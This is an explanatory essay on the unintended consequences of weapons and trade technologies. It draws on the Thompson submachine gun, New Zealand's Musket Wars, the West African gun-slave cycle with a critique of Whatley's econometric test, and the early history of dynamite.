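# Unintended consequences of new weapons and trade tools: what the history of technology teaches about foreseeing them

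## What is an unintended consequence of a technology?

An unintended consequence of a technology is an effect that the people who made, sold or adopted it were not trying to produce. Weapons have had many such effects, and so have the devices and networks that merchants use to trade. Some of these effects surprised everyone, but attentive people expected others, and much of the scholarly debate is about how to distinguish the two.

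Gangsters' use of the Thompson submachine gun, or Tommy gun, is an example of an unintended consequence. In 1917 John T. Thompson, an American general and small-arms expert, learned that the automatic rifle his company was developing had a fatal flaw. He decided to build a machine gun that one man could carry and fire by hand, and called it a "trench broom". According to Brown University's *On The Side of Law and Order*, a chronology drawn from William Helmer's 1969 history of the gun, the First World War ended before the weapon was ready. Production began in March 1921. The American military praised the gun but bought almost none, so Thompson's company, Auto-Ordnance, whose motto was "On the side of law and order", offered it to householders as a "gun for the home" and to the police as an "antibandit" gun, with little success in either market. In September 1925 a Thompson first appeared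 publicly in a gangster's hands, and in February 1929 Al Capone's gang used Thompsons to kill seven people in the St Valentine's Day Massacre. In a last letter to his former chief engineer, Thompson wrote that it worried him to see the gun "so stolen by evil men".

### Unintended and unanticipated

Thompson plainly did not want gangsters to have his gun, but he may or may not have expected them to get it. An *unintended* consequence is an effect that the actor did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An *unanticipated* consequence is one that the actor did not foresee, whether or not it was welcome. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy, but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. An effect can therefore be intended and foreseen,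 unintended but foreseen, or unintended and unforeseen. It cannot be intended but unforeseen, since nobody can aim at a result he has not thought of.

Writers on the subject have often treated "unanticipated" and "unintended" as synonyms. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who began the modern discussion in 1936, put "unanticipated" in the title of his article. In a later and far more widely cited book he used the two words interchangeably, as Faust (2025) points out in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, and "unintended" became the usual term. Frank de Zwart, a policy scholar, argued in 2015 that this change obscured an important distinction. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, summarise his argument that people who make policy often know quite well that a measure may do harm, and proceed anyway. Calling the harm "unintended", which now hints at ignorance, hides the fact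 that somebody made a choice. De Zwart thought that the confusion suited academics too, because they could publish the discovery of a side effect without addressing the harder and more important question of why people who knew of it had gone ahead.

A supplier of weapons can be in exactly this position. It may expect some of its guns to leak to criminals, regret this, and accept it as the price of a sale or an alliance. A harm can also move from one category to the other while the technology stays the same. Auto-Ordnance may have had no idea in 1921 who would end up with its guns. By 1930 it did know, because in that year, according to Small Arms Review, bad publicity about gangsters led it to suspend all but military sales. It resumed commercial sales in 1932. Any gangland shooting with a gun sold after that date was as unintended as before, but the company could no longer call it unanticipated.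 (In its defence, a firm that supplied police equipment had by then taken over the selling, and Auto-Ordnance may have thought the risk smaller.)

Unintended or unforeseen effects can be good. Merton warned against equating unforeseen effects with undesirable ones, and for the economist Friedrich Hayek, as Faust recounts, the market was a beneficial order that nobody had designed. Bocconi University's *Is Technology Our Enemy?* uses the historian Edward Tenner's term "bite-back" for the unexpected and unintended effects of an innovation, and says these are probably negative in most cases, but not all. Tenner, in *A World of Unintended Consequences*, gives the Sydney Opera House as a positive exception. It went 1,300 per cent over budget, but looked like a bargain once it had become Australia's unofficial emblem.

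It is also hard to say what counts as a *consequence* of a technology. Merton strictly defined an action's consequences as only those things that would not have happened without it, but added that in practice results come from the action and its circumstances together. Chicago's gangs would have fought with or without the Thompson, so the gun's consequence is the difference it made to the fighting, which a list of the dead doesn't show. Technological determinism is the view that a technology by itself causes particular social changes. The Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff counts it among several "commonly held but flawed beliefs" about technology, according to *Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation* (Goñi, 2019), a review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*. Historians still dispute how much truth there is in it.

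### Why people fail to foresee

Merton listed the reasons why people who act with a purpose so often fail to foresee the consequences. The list has five entries if the complexity of events is counted as a form of ignorance. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes it as an account of the cognitive limits on correct anticipation.

1. Ignorance. The actor lacks the relevant knowledge, or too many factors interact for anyone to work out the result. The manufacturers who filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s did not know that these gases would damage the ozone layer.
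2. Error. The actor misreads the situation, or assumes that what worked before will work again. Andrews cites a computerised system for doctors' orders, meant to reduce medical error, whose introduction preceded a significant rise in patient deaths because it did not perform in real conditions as its designers expected.
3. Overriding immediate interest, or in Merton's phrase the "imperious immediacy of interest". The actor wants the first result so badly that he does not look beyond it. Merton's example was a benign one from Adam Smith: the investor who thinks only of his own profit and, without meaning to, benefits society.
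4. Basic values. The actor does what his principles require and does not ask what will come of it. Merton took his example from Max Weber: Protestants who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty grew rich, and their riches wore away the austerity that had produced them.
5. Predictions that change the outcome once they are public. Marx forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Merton suggested that the spread of this doctrine encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process that Marx had forecast.

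This list of causes is not a theory. It gives no rule for deciding which cause was at work in a given case, and several may be at work together. Merton promised a full monograph on the problem but never finished it. Tenner suggests that this was perhaps because it might have become a book about everything, and concludes that the subject may suit case studies better than grand theories.

The entries differ in how much research can help. Research can cure some ignorance and correct some errors, but it does much less about interest, because an actor who stands to gain from not knowing has little reason to commission it. In 1922, Auto-Ordnance had a warehouse full of guns that no army wanted. When France ordered 3,000 Thompsons in 1939, the company filled the order from that same original batch. A firm in that position has little reason to think beyond its next customer.

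Public predictions can also be hard to judge afterwards. If people heed a warning and the disaster does not happen, the warning looks mistaken. Counting the predictions that came true therefore undervalues the most useful ones.

### "Unintended" as an excuse

People's interests and values make it hard to tell whether they could not foresee a harm or preferred not to consider it. Some critics go further and argue that people now use the phrase "unintended consequences" mainly to avoid blame.

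Parvin and Pollock argue that people now often use the phrase "unintended consequences" for harms that anyone could foresee but that fall outside the designer's speciality. They illustrate this with a short scene, a composite of conversations they had over the years. An enthusiast for "smart cities" describes a central control system that would clear the traffic ahead of ambulances. His companion objects that the system would allow mass surveillance, that a hacker or a breakdown could disable a whole city, and that a patient who reaches the hospital sooner may still wait there for hours. "Sure," he answers. "There are always unintended consequences." That ends the discussion, although she has just predicted the consequences. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", in which the designer claims authority over one small domain and complete helplessness about everything beyond it. They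 add that designers readily claim the credit when an unplanned effect turns out well.

In Goñi's account, Jasanoff similarly objects that talk of unintended consequences spreads responsibility so thinly that a failure looks like bad luck rather than the result of anyone's decision. But she also grants that harm often occurs without apparent intention, because no single actor is in charge of the whole.

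People also use the phrase "unintended consequences" when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Faust found that it appeared in public statements in the US Congress more than a thousand times in each of the two-year terms from 2007 to 2010, compared with fewer than a hundred times per term up to the 1990s. Politicians of both parties used it, but Faust judges that the most consistent users were conservatives and business representatives opposing new regulation. They often predicted in detail the harm they called unintended. In 2014 a senator told a hearing that the "obvious impact" of a higher minimum wage would be to destroy jobs, and then described those job losses as an unintended consequence. Faust does not say that such arguments are always wrong. Their worth depends on the evidence for the harm they predict.

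The critics are right about the word, but their argument does not establish how much anyone foresaw in a given case, and a scene written to illustrate a habit of speech cannot show how common the habit is. To show that a supplier foresaw a harm, one needs evidence of what that supplier knew and when. Finding after a disaster that someone had warned of it is not enough, because new technologies attract warnings of every kind and most of them do not come true.

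American courts have had to decide what counts as such evidence. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a mail-order pharmacy could be convicted of assisting a small-town doctor's illegal trade in narcotics. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes a later opinion that lists the facts that counted. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The Bureau of Narcotics had already told the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source of supply.

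The later opinion concerned a lawsuit by Mexico against seven American gun manufacturers, which it accused of aiding illegal sales to its drug cartels. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico, as SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* records. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to Mexican traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But knowing that some customers will misuse a product did not amount to taking part in the misuse. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers. Mexico had not named the guilty dealers, and government agencies only sporadically told the companies which dealers had sold the guns recovered from crimes in Mexico.

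In its ruling, the Court did not consider whether the manufacturers had been careful enough, because a federal statute shields gunmakers from suits for ordinary negligence. The two cases do illustrate the difference between general foresight (some of these guns will reach traffickers) and specific foresight (this dealer is supplying them). Any experienced supplier of weapons has general foresight. Specific foresight leaves evidence, such as a warning sent to the supplier before the sale, an order far too large for the customer's stated purpose, or a sudden change in the supplier's own conduct. Auto-Ordnance's suspension of sales in 1930 was a change of this kind, but it shows only that the company knew of the general danger, not that it knew which buyers were passing guns on.

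### The device, its users and its effects

Even an honest and well-informed forecaster has to choose what to predict about a technology: the device (what engineers will manage to build and what it will do), its users (who will get hold of it), or its effects (what will change once they have it). Predicting one of these correctly doesn't guarantee getting the others right.

Thompson was right about the device but wrong about its users for almost two decades. In 1917 he described a hand-held machine gun for one man, and within four years a factory was making it. He expected soldiers to use it, but it went first in small numbers to the police and to Ireland, and then to gangsters. Gangsters are a clear example of unintended users: people, groups or states that get a technology its maker or supplier did not mean them to have. The American military adopted the gun only in 1938, and wartime orders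 eventually brought the total to about 1.75 million. The gun also had unintended effects. Thompson was designing a weapon to clear German trenches, so he had no particular reason to think about American firearms law. Yet public anger at the massacre of 1929, and at a 1931 drive-by shooting in New York that killed a baby, strengthened the campaign for gun control, and legislation followed after Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933.

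Each kind of forecast calls for different knowledge. An engineer can predict a good deal about the device. Predicting its users also requires knowledge of prices, laws, borders and shopkeepers, and of who else might want what the device does. American Rifleman's *The Echo of the Thompson Gun* repeats a remark attributed to Capone, that the Thompson gun was as far ahead of the sawn-off shotgun as the shotgun was ahead of the automatic pistol. He admired it for much the same firepower that Thompson had wanted in the trenches. Predicting effects requires still more knowledge, because they depend on how everybody else responds, including rivals, police forces and voters.

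The same division applies to trade tools, which are devices, networks or procedures that make exchange cheaper or faster, such as telegraph cables and shipping containers. An engineer may describe a telegraph cable perfectly without knowing who will one day read the messages it carries.

Foreseeing effects matters partly because societies cannot easily repair the damage afterwards. Andrews observes that most remedies come after the harm, because a lawsuit usually requires evidence of it and a legislature usually won't take up a problem until it has reached the newspapers. By then the technology has often spread too widely to change easily, a problem that students of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. By the time gun control laws came in the 1930s, the Thompson had been on sale for more than a decade. According to Brown University, the new rules did not help much at first because the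 guns were already on the black market and many shops ignored the law.

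## What happens when guns are sold to rival neighbours?

The Thompson gun spread among people who lived under one government, which could eventually pass a law about it. Many earlier buyers of guns had no such government over them. They were independent communities living side by side, and a sale to one of them could start a loop that the others found hard to stay out of:

1. One group gets guns before its neighbours, usually because it lives nearest to the ships that bring them.
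2. It raids those neighbours, or they fear that it will.
3. The neighbours now need guns too, so they must find something that gun dealers will accept in payment.
4. War provides it. Captives can be put to work producing the goods that pay for guns, as happened in New Zealand, or the dealers may buy the captives themselves, as they did in West Africa.
5. The new guns make further raids easier, and groups further away face the same choice.

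An ordinary arms race tends to slow down when its participants run short of money, but in this loop the fighting helps to pay for itself. The historian David Silverman has described a similar race in North America, according to the American Historical Association. Iroquois nations began trading for Dutch flintlock muskets in the 1630s, and the threat they posed set off an arms race that reached the Pacific Northwest by the eighteenth century.

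### New Zealand's Musket Wars

The Musket Wars were a series of conflicts between Māori tribes, fought mostly between 1818 and 1840. Ngāpuhi, the iwi (tribe) of the Bay of Islands in the far north, had the early advantage. Hepburn-Roper (2022) attributes this to geography in *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, a thesis that draws on shipping manifests printed in Sydney newspapers. More European ships called at the Bay of Islands than at any other New Zealand port, and Ngāpuhi nearly monopolised the firearms trade.

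Ngāpuhi's first serious attempt to use muskets was a disaster. In 1807 or 1808, about 500 of their warriors went south with a handful of muskets to attack two rival iwi. RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a broadcast history, describes how the rivals surprised them during a meal at Moremonui. When Ngāpuhi raised their muskets, the chief Murupaenga ordered his men to drop to the ground. The balls passed overhead, and his men, who had only traditional weapons, cut the musketeers down before they could reload.

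One of the survivors, Hongi Hika, soon became the leading Ngāpuhi chief. He and his wife Turikātuku, his closest adviser, concluded that enough muskets would make Ngāpuhi unbeatable. In 1820 he sailed to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall, worked on a Māori dictionary with scholars at Cambridge, and met George IV. On the way home in 1821 he collected several hundred muskets and a huge supply of ammunition in Sydney.

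The next year about 3,000 Ngāpuhi warriors attacked Mātakitaki, a group of three fortresses where some 5,000 Waikato people had taken refuge. Most of the people inside had never heard massed gunfire, and they panicked. A bridge collapsed under people trying to escape, and many died in the crush. Perhaps 1,500 people died that day, and Ngāpuhi took hundreds of captives.

Tribes within reach of Ngāpuhi now needed muskets urgently. Around 1820 a musket could cost as much as 200 baskets of potatoes, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, a guide for schools. RNZ gives 25 pigs as the alternative price. To produce enough to trade, tribes put their war captives to work in the fields. The extra food bought more guns, which the tribes used to take more captives. European collectors and museums also wanted preserved tattooed heads, and at the height of the demand traders would give a musket for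 two of them. Captors tattooed and killed hundreds of captives to sell their heads.

The loop depended on the potato almost as much as on the musket. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the sweet potato Māori had long cultivated, and because those men were also the warriors, campaigns had to fit around the farming year. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period*, an entry in the national encyclopedia, explains that the potato carried no such restrictions. Women and slaves could grow it, it gave more food per hectare, and a war party could carry it on a long march. The Europeans who brought seed potatoes to New Zealand did not intend to help war parties travel farther.

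The wars also spread when displaced tribes attacked others. In the early 1820s Waikato tribes with muskets drove the chief Te Rauparaha and his people, Ngāti Toa, from their home at Kāwhia. They moved south, seized land around Kāpiti and Wellington, and from 1827 attacked the tribes of the South Island. In 1835 two tribes from his coalition invaded the Chatham Islands and conquered the Moriori who lived there. The obligation of utu, which means something like reciprocity or restoring balance, could spread the fighting further, because a group that had been raided sometimes took utu from people who had no part in the raid.

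The usual estimate of the dead is 20,000, but writers differ in how confident they are in it. RNZ calls it a "best guess". Te Ara says the true number is unknown, but about 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes is likely. The summary of Keane's *Musket wars*, an entry in the same encyclopedia, gives 20,000 as an upper figure ("as many as"). Including indirect deaths makes a large difference because diseases from Europe were arriving at the same time, and war parties and refugees probably helped to spread them. The total therefore depends on how many deaths from disease one attributes to the wars.

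The written record does little to settle this. Missionaries often reported battles at second hand and may have exaggerated them. *The Musket Wars* (2000), a review in the *New Zealand Journal of History*, criticises Ron Crosby's compendium of the wars for having no references. If the toll was about 20,000, it equalled a fifth of a population of roughly 100,000, though spread over more than thirty years. Perhaps 50,000 people in all were killed, injured, enslaved or forced to move.

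The historian James Belich thought that the wars stopped "when and because everyone had them", meaning muskets and potatoes. Hepburn-Roper's figures fit this explanation well. Sydney merchants shipped more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s, but according to NZHistory, large battles had become rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828. Smaller campaigns continued, and Waikato and Ngāi Tahu both launched major expeditions in the 1830s. The number of guns alone therefore doesn't explain the amount of fighting. The most dangerous period seems to have been when some tribes had hundreds of muskets and their neighbours had almost none.

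Other things helped end the wars. Māori engineers designed the "gunfighter pā", a fort whose trenches and raised firing positions deterred attackers. Part-time warriors could not keep up long campaigns while also producing goods to trade for guns. Christian converts refused to take violent utu. Keane adds that once tribes had enough guns, their work returned to normal, as one would expect if fear had driven the extra production.

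### Did the muskets cause the wars?

An older school of historians thought they did. In their view, Europeans introduced the musket, and Māori, who had little control over its effects, used it to devastate one another. Three later historians have objected to this view on different grounds.

Paul D'Arcy and Tom Brooking doubted that the musket was a very good weapon. It was slow to reload and, in Brooking's judgement, unreliable beyond about 50 metres. D'Arcy found cases across the Pacific in which warriors waited for the musketeers to fire and then rushed them, as Murupaenga's men did at Moremonui. Brooking thought the musket was most valuable for executing prisoners, although he accepted that muskets in large numbers could guarantee success.

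Moremonui is weak evidence against that last point, since a handful of muskets cannot show what several hundred would do. Mātakitaki is better evidence of the effect of large numbers, but some of the deaths there came from a stampede the muskets caused. An advantage that depends on surprise does not last, which may be another reason the years just after 1821 were so bloody.

In *Martial arts*, a review of Crosby's book, Pond warned that the musket did not necessarily produce larger armies.

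Angela Ballara raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that Māori society itself caused the wars. War had been the final sanction in disputes long before Europeans came, and tribes in the early nineteenth century fought for customary reasons, whether or not they had muskets. She thought the wars would have happened even if no European had ever landed, though muskets made them more destructive. Hongi's conduct partly supports her. He almost never occupied the land of the people he defeated. He was avenging old losses, including two brothers killed in the battle of 1807, and he named his muskets after Ngāpuhi defeats.

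But custom explains why Hongi wanted to fight better than it explains the scale and reach of the wars he could wage. Ngāpuhi had the same obligations of utu before 1821, yet none of their war parties is known to have done anything like Mātakitaki. By Merton's strict definition, the musket's consequences include only what would not have happened without it. Even if Ballara is right that there would have been wars anyway, the scale and reach of the wars that did happen could still be largely a consequence of the musket trade. The size of the muskets' effect is hard to estimate because muskets, potatoes, European ships and European diseases all arrived within a few decades, and New Zealand has no comparable islands that received the potato but not the gun.

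### Guns and captives in West Africa

In New Zealand most captives worked to produce what the gun dealers wanted, but on the West African coast the dealers wanted the captives themselves. The gun-slave cycle is the hypothesis that imported guns and powder helped people take captives, whose sale paid for more guns and powder.

Few Africans could buy European guns before the late seventeenth century. The matchlock musket worked badly in the tropics, and the Catholic Church forbade its sale to non-Christians. Protestant merchants did not feel bound by the ban. The Dutch began to sell guns in large numbers, the English followed, and the Portuguese soon did the same because they were afraid of losing business. By the 1680s the more reliable flintlock was replacing the matchlock. *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century* (Richards, 1980) tentatively estimated that by 1730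 the Gold and Slave Coasts alone were importing 180,000 guns a year.

Richards also found that slave prices trebled between 1680 and 1720 while gun prices fell sharply, so a ruler with captives to sell could now equip an army. In 1682 a male slave cost a Dutch buyer as much as two long muskets. Richards mentions later rates of 24 to 32 guns for one slave, though the quality of the guns is not known.

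Inikori (1977), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807*, estimated total imports at between 283,000 and 394,000 guns a year, not counting some 50,000 that went to the Congo–Loango region further south. He extrapolated from English evidence, some of it thin. For example, he guessed that English gunmakers outside Birmingham accounted for at least 50,000 guns a year, a figure he called very conservative. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings later gave a lower estimate of about 200,000 a year in the 1780s, still ten times their estimate for the 1680s.

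Inikori argued that the guns were mainly for taking slaves, based on what African sellers wanted in payment from European ships. The sellers of slaves wanted guns most, with the sellers of ivory a distant second. Some historians had suggested that Africans bought guns to protect their crops, but the people who sold crops to the ships were not eager to take guns in payment.

This shows who wanted guns, but not what effect the guns had. The historians Philip Curtin and John Thornton argued that African rulers fought for their own political reasons, bought guns because they were raising larger armies, and sold prisoners as a by-product of war. An 1824 book quotes a king of Asante, in what is now Ghana, saying much the same: "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief." But he said that if he defeated an insolent king, he took the gold and the people. On this account, gun purchases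 and slave exports would rise together even if guns caused no raids.

Eltis and Jennings also doubted that guns explained the growth of the slave trade, because firearms were a shrinking share of imports. Gun imports grew tenfold, but other imports grew faster, so firearms fell from 8.6 per cent of imports in the 1680s to 7.5 per cent in the 1780s.

### Whatley's test

The economist Warren Whatley (2017) tried to settle the matter in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, published in a journal in 2018. He used three annual series from 1699 to 1807: the value of British goods traded for slaves, the number of slaves that British ships bought with them, and the value of British gunpowder sent to Africa. Customs officials valued the goods at fixed prices, mostly those of 1699, so the figures track quantities. Whatley chose powder rather than guns because customs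 clerks kept no separate series for guns, and because powder soon spoils in a damp climate, which makes one year's shipment a fair measure of how much people could shoot.

The logarithms of gunpowder and slave exports had a correlation of 0.80. That proves little, since almost any two things that grow for a century will be correlated. Whatley looked instead for *co-integration*. Two series are co-integrated if each wanders without returning to any fixed level, but some combination of the two keeps returning to the same value.

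If that is so, one can ask what happens after a year in which they have come apart. An *error-correction* model does this by relating this year's change to last year's gap. The part of Whatley's model that matters most here can be written, in simplified form, as:

Δln *S*ₜ = α (ln *G*ₜ₋₁ − β ln *S*ₜ₋₁ + *c*) + (effects of earlier changes) + εₜ

*S* is the number of slaves exported and *G* is gunpowder. The expression in the first brackets is how far last year's powder was above the level that normally went with last year's exports. β describes that normal relation, *c* is a constant, and εₜ is what the model doesn't explain. The coefficient α measures how strongly slave exports respond to this excess. If powder only bought slaves who were already waiting on the coast, extra powder should raise exports only in the same year. If people used it to capture slaves, which takes time, α should be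 positive.

Suppose a port normally receives 100 barrels of powder for every 1,000 captives it sells, and this ratio is constant (so β is 1). One year 120 barrels arrive. The gap is ln 120 − ln 100, or 0.182. If α is 0.15, log sales rise the next year by 0.15 × 0.182, or about 0.027, which takes sales to 1,028 captives. Now suppose British merchants hear of the larger sales and increase their powder shipments a year later by nearly the same percentage.

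| Year | Powder (barrels) | Captives sold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1,000 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 120 | 1,028 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 123 | 1,052 | 0.156 |

If the merchants had kept sending 120 barrels, the gap in the third year would have been 0.132 and sales growth would have been slowing towards zero. Their response keeps the gap open and sales rising, a small-scale version of the gun-slave cycle.

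Whatley's preferred estimate of α was indeed 0.15. His β was far from 1, since in the long run 1 per cent more captives went with about 4.4 per cent more powder. He also found that when slave exports rose, merchants kept increasing their powder shipments for another two or three years. The delay makes sense because a slave ship took about 300 days just to sail from Britain to Africa and on to the Americas, so news of what African sellers wanted could rarely affect shipments before the following year.

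Whatley's graph shows that a 1 per cent increase in powder raised slave exports by an average of half of 1 per cent over five years. He writes 50 per cent, but this is almost certainly a slip, since his simpler calculation gives 0.36 to 0.40 per cent. Even half of 1 per cent adds up to a large increase in slave exports when powder shipments are multiplying.

### How strong is the evidence?

The estimate of α is less secure than the article's summary suggests. In the unweighted data it was 0.12, and a result that large would turn up by chance about one time in five. Whatley's reasonable explanation was that British powder also helped to capture people whom French or Portuguese ships then bought, and vice versa, which blurred the connection. He therefore weighted the powder figures by the British share of trade in the 18 ports that British ships used most. This raised the estimate to 0.15,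 which just misses the usual 5 per cent standard of significance. But the weighted powder figure rises whenever British traders take business from their rivals, even if they bring no extra powder, so the estimate may partly reflect those shifts in trade.

One of Whatley's two further checks was a set of 17 placebo tests, in which he reran the model with another import, such as salt, tobacco or cowrie shells, in place of gunpowder. If African slave dealers were just the people who imported most things, any import might seem to lead to more captives. Most did not. Wrought iron did, but this supports Whatley's finding, because the scholars who compiled the figures suspected that clerks had entered guns under that heading. Glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a residual class of textiles also gave positive results, and those for glass and manufactures were statistically stronger than the result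 for gunpowder. One or two false positives are to be expected in 17 tests. Whatley suggests that glass went to African bead-makers, which may be true but doesn't explain why more glass should be followed by more captives. He says that his finding "survives" the placebo tests, which seems too generous.

The other check used an *instrument*, something that changes the supply of powder for reasons unconnected with Africa. British powder mills expanded in wartime, then lost their main customer when peace came, which left them with spare capacity. Powder was hard to store, so merchants could then get it cheaply for the African trade. Whatley measured spare capacity by comparing each year's government spending on ordnance with its previous peak. Using only the changes in powder that spare capacity explained, he found that 1 per cent more powder was followed a year later by 0.18 or 0.19 per cent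 more slaves, slightly above his other estimate.

The idea is clever, but peace both filled the powder warehouses and made the Atlantic safe for slave ships. Whatley rejected war as an instrument because it was likely to depress the whole trade, and spare capacity has a similar problem because it rises when wars end. He does allow for the total amount of cargo sent, which removes some of the difficulty. Spare capacity is also a rather weak instrument by the standard statistical tests, especially with the weighted figures.

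An earlier draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (2014), gives a further reason for caution. Whatley used much the same data with a simpler method and found the cycle only in the first half of the century. Between 1699 and 1729, every additional 100 pounds of powder was associated with about four more slaves, and more slaves then attracted more powder. This pattern disappeared around 1750, and in its place he found British merchants supplying goods in advance to finance slave-taking, and dumping surplus British military powder in Africa.

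Whatley's draft used dumping to help explain why the cycle ended. The published article used it as the instrument that confirmed the cycle for the whole century. The draft had found that spare capacity affected powder shipments only after 1756, so much of the instrument's strength must come from decades in which Whatley had earlier found no cycle. The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, since the later model allows for slower adjustment and can detect effects that the earlier one missed. But they agree firmly only about the first half of the century, so it is safer to conclude only that there was a cycle in that period.

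It also answers part of the objection from Eltis and Jennings, because powder's share of British cargoes was rising until the middle of the century. For the later decades, Whatley replied that what matters is the amount of powder available for each captive taken, which kept rising, rather than powder's share of cargo. But the amount of everything else per captive rose too, because the price of a slave increased about fivefold in the second half of the century.

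National totals cannot show who shot at whom, so historians' local knowledge is essential. Most of them accept that some kind of cycle operated on the Gold Coast. The state of Denkyira sold captives and gold for guns. Its neighbours formed the Asante confederation for protection, obtained guns, cut off Denkyira's supply, won their independence in 1701 and began conquests of their own. Asante then stopped guns from going north to peoples it meant to keep weak. As late as 1794 the rulers of Futa Jallon, an inland state further west, had few guns and were willing to sell large numbers of slaves to get them for protection against their enemies. This is very close to what the economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described in 1974 as a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off. A state that stayed out of the slave trade got no muskets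 and was therefore in danger of being raided.

Other regions fit the cycle less neatly. Behind the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, David Northrup found no significant armies and thought that most imported guns went to ordinary people for hunting, self-defence and firing at funerals. More recently, G. Ugo Nwokeji describes the Aro, a trading network there, as expanding by force just as the region's exports rose. British traders did not dominate the Gold Coast, where the case for a cycle is strongest, so Whatley's figures only partly reflect that region.

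Several historians have called the gun-slave cycle too simple, and it does not fully explain African politics. Kings had ambitions and quarrels that had nothing to do with Europe. But Curtin's distinction between political and economic wars is hard to maintain once a ruler needs captives to buy guns for his political wars. The evidence supports the moderate claim that guns did not start most of the quarrels but, in some regions and most clearly before 1750, made war profitable and avoiding it dangerous.

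### What the sellers knew

Some of the people who supplied the guns understood this well. In 1700 the head of the Dutch trading posts on the Gold Coast reported that no goods were in more demand than firearms. His successor in 1730 described most of the cycle that Whatley later modelled mathematically. He wrote that the guns and powder Europeans had brought "have caused terrible wars between the Kings and Princes" of the coast, and that Europeans bought the prisoners at ever higher prices, which encouraged the victors to revive old disputes and attack again.

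People in England knew this too. In 1756 Parliament banned private exports of arms and gunpowder because of war with France. Liverpool merchants protested that they could not trade with Africa without them, and got an exemption within months. The Birmingham gunmaker Samuel Galton, a large supplier to the African trade, was a Quaker. Fellow Quakers, according to Inikori, gave him a good deal of trouble because his guns encouraged war and slaving in Africa, but his firm continued to make them.

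The wars were therefore anticipated, at least by 1730. It is harder to say whether they were unintended. Whatley rejects the idea that Europeans plotted to set Africans against each other, and points instead to competition, since a trader who refused to sell guns would have lost his customers to one who did. This describes the trader's position fairly, and governments later tried to change it by agreeing to restrict arms sales to Africa. But a slave trader had come for captives and knew how people became captives, which makes him different from a gunmaker who regrets that criminals use his product.

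Samuel Marsden, who led the Anglican mission in New Zealand, forbade his missionaries to deal in muskets. Not all of them obeyed, and RNZ counts some missionaries among those who gave Māori access to guns. The ban would probably have achieved little even if all of them had obeyed, because Hongi could buy muskets from ships' captains. He never became a Christian, but he had encouraged the missionaries to settle because he expected a mission to attract trading ships, and by 1815 more and more ships were anchoring at his home in Kerikeri. Sydney merchants also had a strong reason to keep the trade going, since muskets helped to secure whale and seal products from New Zealand waters. These products made up 42 per cent of the value of the town's exports in 1830.

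The missionaries could see that muskets made the wars worse. They later lobbied for the Treaty of Waitangi, signed with Britain in 1840, partly in the hope that British intervention would stop the fighting. They were much less able to foresee how the wars would affect land ownership. The Native Land Court later ruled that tribal boundaries were to be those of 1840, which gave legal force to the changes made by two decades of musket warfare. Around New Plymouth and Whanganui, settlers bought land while some or all of its owners were away, having withdrawn under pressure from Waikato. Disputes over such purchases led to several of the wars between the British Crown and Māori in the following decades.

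## How do civilian goods become weapons?

Many weapons began as ordinary goods, unlike the muskets sold to Māori and West African buyers, which were made as weapons. In the 2000s insurgents set off roadside bombs with mobile phones and garage-door openers, which armies had not expected, as Hammes (2020) recalls in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. Goods with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use.

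A civilian product that becomes a weapon usually began as a manufacturer's attempt to make a difficult job easier. To sell widely, the product has to be cheap, simple enough for people with little training, safe to carry and strong enough for the work. A small group with violent aims wants the same qualities, because it has no factory and little money and must get its weapons past the police. Improvements for ordinary customers therefore tend to help the group as well, and the manufacturer can rarely deny them to the group without making the product worse for everyone else. Dynamite is the classic case, and hobby drones have followed much the same pattern.

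### What Nobel changed

For centuries the only explosive miners and soldiers had was black powder. Nitroglycerine, a liquid discovered in 1847, was much stronger, but it was hard to set off reliably and easy to set off by accident. The Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel used a detonator to set it off reliably, and began selling the liquid in the 1860s as "blasting oil". The accidents that followed nearly ruined him. According to Invention & Technology, American railways and steamship lines refused to carry nitroglycerine, and Britain, France and Belgium all but outlawed its possession. A New York hotel asked Nobel to leave with his samples, and then his own factory near Hamburg blew up.

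The danger of nitroglycerine also limited its misuse, because anyone who carried it a long way risked being hurt in an explosion. Dynamite removed much of this risk. Nobel found that kieselguhr, a soft, porous earth, stabilised the liquid. Live Science's *Happy Birthday, Dynamite* explains that workers could knead the mixture like clay and pack it into cardboard tubes. Nobel also called it "Nobel's Safety Powder".

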